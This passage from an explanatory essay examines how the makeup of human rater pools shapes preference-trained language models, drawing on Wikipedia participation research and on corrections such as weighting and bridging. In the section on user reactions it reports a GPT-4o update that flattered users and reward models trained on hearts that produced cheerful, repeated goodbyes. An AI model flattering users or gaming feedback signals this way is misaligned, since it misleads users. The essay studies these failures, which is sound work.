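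Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps by location, ethnicity and religion may come from an uneven global distribution of raters, and that the gender gap is small because men and women are more evenly represented, but they had no data on who the raters were. Men and women gave similar ratings in most of the studies described earlier, so the gender gap could be small even if nearly all the raters were men.

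Two of the nine models were both built on Mistral 7B but used different preference data. Their religion gaps were 14.9 and 9.9 points, which suggests that the data matters, although their developers may also have made other choices differently.

The reverse comparison, which uses the same preference data with different base models, shows how easily an observer could blame the raters for a bias that came from the base model. When researchers asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love". One built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same ratings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference across ten reward models, with the Gemma-based ones favouring words about relationships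 and the Llama-based ones favouring words about individual achievement.

Christian and colleagues found the same leaning in the underlying language models before any preference training. They also trained their own reward models on identical data, and the difference persisted. One-word answers are a narrow test, and Movva and colleagues point out that it is unclear how far such results carry over to ordinary requests. Even so, an auditor should ask the base model the same questions before attributing a reward model's values to its raters.

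### Questioning the finished model

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, is the best-known study of finished models, and Elle adapted its method. The researchers put Pew's multiple-choice questions to language models and compared the probability the models gave each answer with the share of Americans who had chosen it. Models trained without human feedback came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closer to liberal, better-educated and wealthier people, a group the researchers noted was similar to the published profile of the InstructGPT contractors.

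That resemblance is suggestive, but the profile came from 19 people, and the company chose its contractors partly because they agreed with its researchers. Written instructions or example answers could also have produced the shift.

Matching a model to a group can also pick out the wrong group, because training can exaggerate a majority among the raters. In the earlier example of training with a weak penalty, a 62.5% majority became 99.4% of the model's answers. Suppose one group, 62.5% of whom favour a policy, supplies all the ratings, while a second group, 90% of whom favour it, supplies none. With only two possible answers, the trained model's alignment would be 0.63 with its own raters and 0.91 with the second group, so an auditor would name the second group even though it supplied no ratings.

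Survey questions are also an odd way to examine a chatbot, because few users ask one to choose from a pollster's list. A model that picks "strongly agree" may give a balanced answer when someone raises the subject in conversation. Elle cites work by Röttger and colleagues (2024) showing that models often refuse such questions, give invalid answers, or change their answers when the format changes. An auditor should therefore vary the wording and also ask for the kinds of help users want, such as advice on a dispute with a landlord.

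A more recent study, by Zhang and colleagues, looked at how much preferences vary instead of matching models to groups. It compared 21 leading models with 15,000 people in five countries and found much less variation among the models, according to the summary in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). This fits the theory that training suppresses minority tastes, but the models could also agree because they were trained on similar text. For the newest commercial models, even a clear match with some group would be hard to explain, because the companies no longer publish who their raters are.

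### Training on one group's ratings at a time

An experiment can hold everything constant except who does the rating. Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to judge a chatbot's replies to prompts related to gender. The replies came from a model without safety training, so some were offensive. Each person rated five replies from the same collection for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

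The researchers then trained separate copies of seven language models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from different groups. Each group in a comparison supplied the same number of ratings. The researchers compared groups by gender, politics and ethnicity but not by country, so the experiment does not show whether German ratings produce a different model from American ones.

| Ratings compared | Quality measured | Advantage of the first group's models (points) |
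|---|---|---|
| Women's and men's | Avoiding toxicity | 3.4 |
| Liberals' and conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 5.0 |
| White and Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 4.7 |

In all three comparisons, the models trained on the more lenient group's ratings scored lower. Men had rated the original replies as less toxic than women had, and conservative and Black participants had rated those replies as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants had. A higher score does not necessarily mean a better model for everyone, because people disagree about what emotional awareness looks like.

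This is the clearest evidence here that changing the raters can change a model's behaviour. But the comparison is extreme, because each model was trained entirely on one group's ratings. If the effect were proportional to a group's share of the ratings, raising liberals' share from 50% to 85% would change emotional awareness by about 1.75 points. As the previous section showed, the effect can be much larger or smaller, depending on how close the pool is to an even split. Training separate models on two random halves of the same group would show how much models differ by chance.

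How the researchers processed the ratings often mattered more than who gave them. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than keeping only the majority rating, and using a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than using a yes-or-no scale.

In a related experiment, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) trained three copies of a model from the company Cohere, varying how much of the training data came from Chatbot Arena. Each copy was compared with a small Llama model on ArenaHard, a test of 500 difficult arena prompts. The Cohere model won 23.5% of the comparisons with no arena data, 42.7% with 30% arena data, and 49.9% with 70%, more than double the first figure. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% with no arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%.

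LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this result says little about the real arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts and a language model, not a person, picked the winners. The objection is fair if the result is read as a doubling of success with human voters. Singh and colleagues had already defended ArenaHard by noting that its rankings correlate at 98.6% with the arena's own. But a test that ranks existing models well may become less reliable once developers train on similar material. Several of the *Leaderboard Illusion* researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

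Even if the gain is real, it may have little to do with voters' tastes. On Arena, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month, so a model could improve by becoming familiar with the questions. To isolate the effect of the votes, researchers would have to train two models on the same prompts and answers and shuffle the votes for one of them.

### Learning from users' reactions

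Checks can miss a problem that matters to users, as happened with the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably contributed to that flattery. According to OpenAI, its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

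Meta has published a more detailed experiment with a similar signal. Users of its assistant can put a heart on a message, and do so for about one in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it, at different weights, with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested the resulting models by randomly assigning users to them.

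| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is equivalent to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Replies became more cheerful, and the model trained with the greatest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished talking. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one, so the reward model had learned when people click as well as what they like.

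Another Meta team found the same problem with thumbs-up reactions to its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel* that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They rarely gave one to a clarifying question, even if it led to a better answer, so the reward model favoured long replies over clarifying questions. The proportion of positive reactions also varied between activities such as romantic role-play and making images, so the reward model could predict a reaction from the activity rather than the quality of the reply. The team decided against using these signals directly as a training target. It used them only to help choose replies for its training examples, and relied mainly on trained annotators for its rewards.

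All of this could happen even if the people who click were typical users. A company could separate the effect of who clicks from the effect of when they click by asking a random sample of users to rate replies from random points in their conversations. If frequent and infrequent clickers gave similar ratings when asked, but those ratings differed from the ordinary clicks, the difference would come mainly from when people click rather than who they are.

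## Deciding which lessons from Wikipedia carry over

Much of the best evidence on unequal participation comes from Wikipedia, and it applies to some raters better than to others. OpenAssistant's volunteers and visitors to public arenas are the most like Wikipedia's editors. Paid raters are the least like them, because a company has so much control over its raters that its own preferences may count for more than theirs.

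### Who chooses the people and the work

A Wikipedia editor can choose to write only about midwifery, but a paid rater usually judges whatever answers come next, so the company can control both the mix of subjects and how much each person does. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, which researchers collected from 3,603 paid raters in five countries. The median rater completed 26 conversations and nobody completed more than 249, so the busiest 1% (36 people) supplied at most about 16% of the conversations, even if all of them reached that maximum. That is far less than the busiest 1% contributed on the health forums that van Mierlo studied, so the 1% rule is a poor guide to paid work unless the employer lets people do as much as they like.

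Control over entry also lets a company filter opinions. InstructGPT's threshold of 75% agreement with the researchers was a soft limit and one test among several, but even a mild filter can change the mix of opinions in a pool. Suppose half the applicants agree with the researchers 80% of the time, the other half agree 70% of the time, and the test has 20 comparisons. About 80% of the first group and 42% of the second would reach the threshold. The resulting pool would be split about 66 to 34, even though the two groups' agreement rates differ by only 10 percentage points.

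The same researchers also hired some raters without screening them. These raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of older models about as often as the screened raters did, which suggests that screening had little effect on that result. But both groups came from the same suppliers, and the models differed so much in quality that the comparison is weak evidence about close choices that depend on taste.

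The content of a screening test is a good clue to its effect. If candidates failed because they missed factual errors, the test probably improved the ratings. If they failed because they found a joke offensive and the researchers did not, it probably narrowed the range of opinion among the raters.

### What the instructions ask for

The InstructGPT researchers had raters put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the finished models. They also told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and suspected that this was partly why the model hedged on simple questions. Someone who saw only the finished model might have attributed the hedging to unusually cautious raters rather than to the instructions.

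Instructions can also widen or narrow the differences between groups. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) cites a study in which the gap between social groups' judgements of arguments varied widely depending on the guidelines they followed. In the earlier example of the user panicking about a presentation, group A picks the brisk reply 70% of the time and group B picks it 20% of the time. Suppose the instructions tell raters to prefer short replies, and both groups obey in 80% of cases and follow their own taste in the rest. Group A now picks the brisk reply 94% of the time and group B 84%, so the company could still train a brisk model even if it recruited only from group B.

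Community Alignment, by contrast, told raters to follow their own opinions instead of an outside standard. The makeup of the pool matters much more when raters give their own opinions, so a reader who finds a skewed pool should check the instructions before deciding how much to worry.

Examples in the instructions can also influence crowdworkers. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) found recurring word patterns in researchers' examples, and crowdworkers can end up following these patterns. Even detailed instructions leave room for raters' own views. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that a rater still has to interpret the user's request, work out which principles apply and decide which should take priority if they conflict.

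A developer could measure the effect of its instructions by randomly splitting one pool of raters in half and having the two halves rate the same answers under different guidelines. If the ratings differ more between the halves than between demographic groups, rewriting the guidelines would probably change the ratings more than recruiting different people would.

### Arguing in public and judging alone

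Wikipedia's rules require articles to be neutral, contain no original research and rest on sources that readers can check. An editor with a good source can therefore overrule a dozen people who know nothing about the subject. A person rating language-model answers usually can't overrule other raters this way. If five people vote on a medical answer and only one notices that the dose is wrong, the other four can outvote that person.

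Public argument has its own biases. Ford and Wajcman (2017), in *'Anyone can edit', not everyone does*, point out that consensus on Wikipedia may only mean that people have stopped arguing. Editors who know the policies well and use specialised software have an advantage, and in one study the paper cites, a fairly small number of longstanding users managed article deletions. Someone who hates such disputes can still rate a language model's answer in seconds, with no opponent to wear them down. Findings that conflict drives people away from Wikipedia are therefore unlikely to hold for raters who work alone, though they might hold in a project like OpenAssistant, where volunteers judge each other's work.

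Ford and Wajcman mainly argue that Wikipedia's rules and software exclude some knowledge regardless of who edits. In one project, Wikipedians interviewed local experts about subjects in India, Malaysia and South Africa that had little coverage online. Editors on the English Wikipedia objected that nobody could verify the material independently. Recruiting more editors from those countries would not have changed that requirement. This lesson carries over well to rating, where a more varied pool of raters may still have to apply narrow instructions.

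Paid raters do not always work in isolation. InstructGPT's raters could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and Anthropic's early project had a similar channel. Coyne notes that Anthropic's arrangement diluted the raters' judgements with those of the company's researchers. A reader can tell which kind of process produced a dataset by finding out whether raters could explain their choices, who answered them, and whether a good objection could change the recorded rating.

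### Filling a gap and shifting an average

If Wikipedia has no article on an important woman scientist, someone can write one next year without deleting others' work. A missing group of raters is harder to compensate for. In the earlier pool, group A supplied 85% of the ratings, and 62.5% of all ratings favoured the brisk reply. If that pool contained 10,000 ratings, the developer would need about 4,170 more from group B to bring the two replies level. It would then have to retrain the model, and until it did, every user would get answers based on the old average.

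The contrast is not always sharp. Some gaps in Wikipedia are hard to fill because the sources are missing or one-sided. Ford and Wajcman report that when Zara Rahman tried to give more prominence to Hedy Lamarr's work on early wireless technology, another editor undid the changes on the grounds that historical sources treated Lamarr's acting career as more significant. Preference data can have gaps too. If nobody asks about caring for an elderly parent, a few people who write prompts on the subject can add something useful without outvoting anyone.

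Wikipedia's successes in closing content gaps are a better guide to faults that one person can repair by adding something than to faults that require outvoting other people.

### What outsiders can check

Wikipedia's edit histories are public, while companies publish little about who their raters are or how much work each one does.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* argues for releasing each rater's individual judgements so that other researchers can study why raters disagree. A published result of 60% to 40% might come from two groups with opposite tastes, from individual differences unrelated to any group, or from people answering carelessly. If each rating were linked to a rater, even by pseudonym, outsiders could begin to tell these cases apart. They would also need those links to apply the methods used to measure concentration on Wikipedia, however similar the two pools of contributors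 may be.

### What the raters are for

Whether a skewed pool of raters is a fault depends on what the raters are supposed to do. Coyne's three roles for raters lead to different kinds of requirements, and the differences are easiest to see in a pool with hardly anyone over 65.

Coyne argues that concerns about representation are misplaced if the raters are there to extend the designers' judgement. The designers can overrule any rater who disagrees with them. People may well object that the designers should not decide the matter, but hiring older raters to apply the designers' views would not answer that objection.

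If the raters are giving evidence, what the pool needs depends on what the evidence is about. For a question of fact, such as whether a reply could hurt someone, Coyne thinks a wide range of experience matters more than the right proportions. Two or three older raters might notice that an exercise plan is dangerous for someone with brittle bones, and another twenty might add little. For evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a joke offensive, proportions matter. The simplest approach is a pool that resembles the community, though people who are unusually good at judging what others think could also provide this evidence.

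If the raters have authority, leaving out older people denies them a share in the decision. On this view, the raters are something like a small legislature whose choices bind the company, because the raters represent the public and the company has agreed to respect their decisions. Even a perfect prediction of what older people would have chosen could not replace their participation, because the authority comes from who the raters are.

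Companies rarely say which role they intend raters to play, but their methods offer clues. Testing raters against the designers' own answers suggests the first role. Asking whether most people would find something offensive suggests that raters' answers are being used as evidence, while asking whether a system should be allowed to produce it suggests that raters are being given authority. Measuring how often raters agree with each other is a sensible check on questions of fact, but makes little sense if they are supposed to represent people who disagree. Coyne also warns against presenting ratings as the public's or as independent experts' while selecting raters for agreement with the company, which makes it look as if the company has handed over responsibility that it has kept.

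Wikipedia's rules bar editors from publishing their own views, so editors mostly contribute evidence about facts. Research on its missing contributors is therefore most useful for rating tasks that need a range of knowledge, and less useful for deciding whose values should prevail when people disagree.

Coyne recommends using different raters for different questions. Qualified people would check medication doses, a sample of the community would judge offensiveness, and a representative group would decide whether a chatbot should take a stand on a political controversy. The company could make most decisions about tone, because it owns the product and has a reputation to protect. This argument for company control is weaker for people whose employer or school chose the chatbot for them.

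### Models and written principles in place of raters

Some developers now have a language model rate answers according to written principles. This avoids the problem of who turns up to rate, but people still have to write the principles, and the model learned to interpret them from text and ratings that other people produced. Coyne sees the principles as an extension of the designers' judgement and the model as a source of evidence about what the words mean.

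Principles leave many decisions open. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge which of two answers better fit each of 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. The principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs in two sets of safety ratings. On the rest, they either agreed or favoured neither answer. Where they agreed, human raters had still chosen the opposite answer 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% of the time in the second dataset.

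Buyl and colleagues call this an arbitrary use of raters' discretion. That seems too harsh, because nobody had given the raters this list and GPT-4o may have misjudged what some of the principles implied. The result does show that applying the list would have produced different data.

Models also settled conflicts between principles differently from people. GPT-4o ranked 35% of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from Anthropic's raters, and DeepSeek-V3 did so for 53%, about what a random order would give. Reward models trained on those raters' choices came closer to the raters, reversing 14% and 21% of the pairs. Newer models may behave differently, but developers can't assume that an AI rater will weigh principles as their human raters did.

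An AI rater can agree closely with human raters and still miss minority preferences. In *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed with each other almost 80% of the time, AI raters agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, and agreement between human and AI raters reached 90%. The paper concludes that AI ratings reliably reflect human preferences. But if 90% of people preferred the same answer to each question, two people chosen at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). An AI rater that always chose the majority's answer would agree with people 90% of the time without ever recording the preference of the other 10%.

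The way a developer uses its principles can also give some views more weight. Under Anthropic's earlier constitution, its written principles for Claude, the model drew one principle at a time when comparing answers. Suppose three principles favour a sympathetic reply and one favours a brisk reply. If the model draws each equally often and follows it, the sympathetic reply wins 75% of the comparisons. Writing one idea as three principles is then like giving one rater three votes. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that replaced the list with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. The number of entries should now matter less, and the model's interpretation of the text should matter more.

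OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains who writes the company's description of how its models should behave. Any employee can suggest changes, dozens have contributed text, and staff from various departments approve the final version. The public can send comments, and OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people that led to some changes. A few dozen people at one company are a much smaller group than OpenAssistant's volunteers, but anyone can read a published rule and object to it, which is much harder to do with preferences averaged inside a reward model. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document, and that greater intelligence will not settle which values should win.

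In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including care and faithfulness to human intent, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. The update also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). More now depends on the model's judgement of what someone wants, so it will be harder to trace one of its habits to a particular rule.

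The Model Spec lets users change many defaults. Someone in group B can ask for sympathetic replies and get them, even if most raters preferred something else. This greatly reduces the harm from a skewed pool of raters for people who know what they want and think to ask for it. Others will still get the default, much as many of Wikipedia's readers never learned that they could edit it.

Written principles move much of the participation problem from raters to the people who write the principles, and leave some of it in the model that applies them. A small group of experts may well do better than a large pool of volunteers on questions of serious harm. But on questions of taste or values, readers should ask who wrote the principles as carefully as they would ask who rated the answers.

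### Which findings carry over

| Finding from Wikipedia | Volunteer datasets and arenas | Paid pools |
|---|---|---|
| Being open to everyone does not make a pool representative | Carries over | Carries over if the company takes whoever applies |
| Most contributors are men | Carries over if recruitment relies on mostly male communities | Does not carry over to the early pools with published figures |
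| People who answer surveys differ from those who do not | Carries over | Carries over if the survey is voluntary |
| A few people do most of the work | Carries over if nothing limits heavy users, though some arenas may be more even | Carries over if raters can take as much work as they like |
| A skewed pool does not always skew the content | Carries over | Carries over |
| Rules shape the content whoever takes part | Carries over if the project has detailed guidelines | Carries over |
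| Conflict drives some people away | Carries over if participants judge each other's work | Does not carry over to raters who work alone |
| A few keen people can fill a gap | Carries over if they can write prompts or answers | Does not carry over to raters who only compare assigned answers |
| One person with a good source can overrule many others | Does not carry over to ordinary votes | Carries over if an expert reviews disputed ratings |
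| Outsiders can count each person's contributions | Carries over if the published data identifies raters by pseudonym | Carries over if the company publishes such data |

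## Correcting a skewed pool

Before choosing a remedy, a developer has to decide whose preferences the data should reflect. Suppose 850 men and 150 women rate a chatbot's answers. If the target population is the country's adults, about 500 of the 1,000 raters should be women. If it is the chatbot's users, and 70% of them are men, 300 should be. The developer also has to choose between counting people equally and counting conversations equally, which would give frequent users more weight.

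The right correction also depends on whether the aim is equal voice, as on a question of taste, or accuracy. If raters are judging whether a reply gives a safe dose of a medicine, and 100 of them are pharmacists, weighting the pool to match the public would cut the pharmacists' influence to well under 1% and make the data less accurate.

### Recruiting different people

The earliest remedy is to recruit a better pool. A *quota* reserves a fixed number of places for each group, so recruiters keep looking for women after the men's places are full. Quotas guarantee how many people come from each group, but those people are still volunteers. In HUMAINE, for example, Petrova and colleagues used quotas but recruited everyone through Prolific, so all the participants had already chosen to take part in paid research.

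Some quotas are also hard to fill. Copas, Burkill and colleagues (2020), in *An evaluation of whether propensity score adjustment can remove the self-selection bias*, examined four British web surveys on sexual behaviour, each with at least 2,000 participants from market-research panels. Two had extra quotas for traits such as age on leaving education. Both had too few people who had left before 17, and one also had too few infrequent drinkers, large households and people who disapproved of same-sex relationships. The researchers had to relax the quotas to finish on time. Rater pools may well have the same difficulty, since the early paid ones also had too few people without degrees.

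A *probability sample* avoids some of this by inviting people chosen at random instead of waiting for volunteers. It costs much more, and people can still refuse.

Wider recruitment can correct some of the skew, as it did in the Community Alignment dataset. Its paid raters lived in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of their comparisons were in languages other than English. A subset of 2,215 raters is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country, though not by education.

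Before collecting the data, the researchers tested whether recruitment alone would be enough by comparing 21 models with 15,000 people, as described earlier. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of people, who chose between answers written to express different values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that the models' answers to the same everyday questions in English matched only 41% of those preferences. In 60–80% of cases, four answers from the same model included none that leaned towards tradition, or none that put security ahead of self-expression. A religious rater who wants an answer that mentions faith can't choose one if all four are secular.

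Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values in a single request. This raised the share of four-answer sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one answer stressing security from 30% to 53%.

To test whether this helped training, the researchers had GPT-4o play a rater with fixed values and choose between answers to the same prompts. Models trained on its choices between ordinary answers expressed those values better than the original model only about half the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. Models trained on its choices between the varied answers did so about 70–90% of the time. This held even when the ordinary answers came from 21 different models.

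Because the simulated rater stayed the same, the improvement must have come from the answers, so the experiment does not measure what recruiting a wider range of people adds. Researchers could test that by training one model on Community Alignment's balanced subset and another on an unbalanced subset of the same size. Varied answers can also mislead a reward model if they differ in ways unrelated to the question, as with the irrelevant remarks about sustainability that Community Alignment's raters disliked.

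Another approach is to use existing surveys. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) started from the Integrated Values Survey, which interviewed nationally representative samples in 92 countries. It drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, chosen so that each group matched its country's population on sex, age and education. Language models then turned each person's survey answers into everyday dilemmas with a preferred and a rejected reply, about 500,000 in all.

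Using survey answers to generate preference data reaches people who would never sign up to rate chatbots. But the respondents never saw the replies, so the data depend on a language model's guess about what someone who values obedience in children, for example, would want to hear from a chatbot. The researchers correctly predicted which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% of the time using the generated replies. Chance would give 20%, so the replies preserved most of the difference between countries.

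### Weighting the ratings already collected

If the ratings are already in, a developer can count some of them more than others. *Post-stratification* weights the groups in a sample so that their shares match those in the target population. To make the pool of 850 men and 150 women count as half men and half women, assuming everyone gave the same number of ratings:

1. Divide women's target share by their actual share: 0.50/0.15 = 3.33. Each woman's ratings count 3.33 times.
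2. Do the same for men: 0.50/0.85 = 0.59.
3. Multiply each rating's effect on the reward model by its rater's weight.

Suppose 60% of the men and 40% of the women prefer brisk answers. The unweighted figure is 57%. The weighted figure is 50%, which is correct if these raters are typical of men and women generally.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the result now depends heavily on 150 people. The formula for the effective number of raters gives 1,000²/(850 × 0.59² + 150 × 3.33²), or about 510. The typical random error rises from 1.6 percentage points to 2.2, which is worth accepting to remove a bias of 7 points. If the target were the chatbot's users, 70% of them men, the weights would be 0.82 and 2, and the effective number would be 850.

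Weighting by more traits at once soon produces extreme weights. If women over 65 without a degree make up 5% of adults but only one person in a pool of 1,000, her ratings would each count 50 times. If the pool includes no such women, weighting cannot add their preferences.

A more serious problem is that the women who joined may differ from those who did not. Suppose 60% of men and 60% of women prefer brisk answers, but 80% of the women who signed up to test chatbots do. The unweighted figure is 63%, only 3 points too high. Weighting gives these women more influence and raises the figure to 70%, which is 10 points too high, even though the pool now has the right proportion of women.

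The four British web surveys show that this is a practical risk. Copas and colleagues compared them with a large national survey that interviewed people in person at randomly chosen addresses. They weighted the web surveys using propensity scores, the method Hill and Shaw used on Wikipedia's editors, and checked 22 results. Weighting on demographic traits alone increased the average bias in most of the web surveys.

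Adding information about sexual identity, habits and attitudes reduced the bias for men but made little difference for women. In the best of the four surveys, the share of men reporting a recent male partner fell from 7.9% to 3.6%, close to the national survey's 3.0%. But the share who had ever taken cannabis hardly changed from 41%, compared with 49% nationally. Even with the richest set of traits, 15 of the 22 results for men and 9 of the 22 for women were still noticeably biased. Some of the remaining gap may not be bias, since people may admit more to a website than to an interviewer.

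For men, sexual identity helped most because it was related both to joining a web panel and to the behaviour under study. For raters, the equivalent might be how much they use or trust AI. A developer could ask its raters and a random sample of users the same questions about this.

### Estimating satisfaction from a few clicks

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data need a different kind of correction. In the earlier example, 70% of readers liked a reply, but the company received 14 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down because dissatisfied readers were five times as likely to click. If the company knew that ratio, it could divide the 30 by five to get 6, and 14 out of 20 gives the true figure of 70%. But it can't learn the ratio from the clicks alone, and if it guessed 2.5 instead of five, it would get 54%.

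*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) builds assumptions of this kind into a statistical model. The model sorts conversations into topics and assumes that satisfied users click about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as often, though both numbers can vary by topic. It then weights each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of clicks.

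The researchers tested the method on a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored every answer, and they simulated users who clicked on only some of the answers. The true share of good answers was 62.5%. Counting clicks gave 26.2%, an error of 36 points, while the correction gave 54.8%, an error of about 8. Similar models without the assumptions about clicking were off by 22 to 33 points.

The corrected estimate is still imprecise, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. When the simulated users clicked equally often whether or not they were satisfied, the correction increased the error from 2.5 points to 12.5. The correction also discarded 49% of the conversations because they did not fit any topic. It uses no information about who the users are, so it would not correct for a shortage of older people among those who click.

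Copying an answer is another sign of approval, but a user may like an answer and have no reason to copy it. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to estimate separately whether the user liked an answer and whether they were likely to act on it. They prove that this removes the bias if both estimates are correct, which is hard to check in a real product.

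### Training for more than one group

All these corrections produce one score for everybody. When groups want different things, a developer can instead keep their preferences separate. In the example of the user panicking about a presentation, 70% of group A prefer the brisk reply and 80% of group B prefer the sympathetic one. The table shows how often members of each group would get the reply they prefer.

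| What the developer trains | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| One model that always gives the brisk reply | 70% | 20% |
| One model that does as well as possible for the worse-off group | 50% | 50% |
| A separate model for each group | 70% | 80% |
| A model for each person, with perfect knowledge of their taste | 100% | 100% |

The second row is a *max-min* objective, which maximises the satisfaction of the least satisfied group instead of the average. Here it means giving each reply half the time. If A makes up 85% of users, the share of users who get their preferred reply falls from 62.5% to 50%. Whether that is fair depends on how much worse a brisk reply is for someone in B than a sympathetic one is for someone in A, and comparisons do not record this. It also depends on how the developer draws the groups, since a max-min rule protects only the groups the developer has defined. The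 coffee experiment by Brodkey and colleagues suggests that using group membership can help the worst-off group.

Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate small Llama model on data from each of five countries, India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They then compared the models' answers to 900 dilemmas with published cultural profiles of each country. Training reduced the average gap between answers and profiles by up to 27.7%. However, the profiles came from a survey of middle managers, who are not typical of their countries.

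The researchers also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of their country's values. The participants chose the newly trained models' answers more often. The test used the prompts on which the models differed most, so users might notice less difference in ordinary conversations. The researchers could not run it in Malaysia or Zimbabwe because Prolific had too few participants there. A model built around what is typical of a country may also serve that country's minorities badly.

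Personalised models avoid assigning people to groups, but they need much more data from each person. The median Community Alignment rater made 67 comparisons, while the median PRISM participant made 19. If someone preferred brisk answers 70% of the time and every comparison tested that preference, an estimate from 67 comparisons would typically be within about 6 percentage points of the true rate, and one from 19 within about 11. Real comparisons cover many tastes at once, so the errors would be larger, and new users have no history to estimate from.

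Personalisation also reduces privacy. To run a separate model for religious users, a company has to know or guess who is religious, and a long record of someone's choices could reveal their politics or health. A personalised model could also learn to flatter each user in the most effective way. Letting people state what kind of answers they want requires less data and lets them decide.

### Looking for agreement across divides

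The opposite approach, called *bridging*, is to look for what opponents agree on. In *Community Notes*, the fact-checking system on the social network X, volunteers write short notes correcting or adding context to posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other have found it helpful.

The system works out who disagrees with whom from the ratings alone. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and fits an equation that Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, write in essentially this form:

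predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the general level of ratings, *i*ᵤ is how generous rater *u* is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful note *n* seems regardless of the rater's viewpoint. The numbers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a line of disagreement. Their product raises the predicted rating when they are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. Shops and streaming services use this technique, called *matrix factorisation*, to recommend things that suit a person's taste. Community Notes uses it to separate a note's helpfulness from raters' viewpoints, and judges the note mainly by *i*ₙ.

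Suppose 95% of left-leaning raters and 5% of right-leaning raters find one note helpful, while 75% of both sides find a second note helpful. If 85% of the raters lean left, the first note has the higher simple average, 81.5% to 75%. Let *μ* be 0.2 and every *i*ᵤ be zero, and place the two sides at 1 and −1. The equation then fits the first note with an *i*ₙ of 0.30 and an *f*ₙ of 0.45, and the second with an *i*ₙ of 0.55 and an *f*ₙ of zero. X's threshold for *i*ₙ is about 0.4, so only the second note could appear. The real system also pulls these numbers towards zero when there are few ratings, and has further checks. The fitted values would be the same if only 60% of the raters leaned left, so bridging can cope with a lopsided pool as long as both sides supply enough ratings.

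X's Community Notes algorithm copes less well when a small share of people cast most of the ratings. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) examined about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people up to December 2025. About 20% of the raters cast 80% of the ratings, and the most active were also the most politically polarised. When the researchers reran X's published algorithm without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) were no longer shown. Part of this effect may come simply from having fewer ratings. Removing ten ordinary raters would not be a fair comparison, because they cast far fewer ratings, but removing as many ratings at random as the ten cast would show how much the result depends on who those ten people are.

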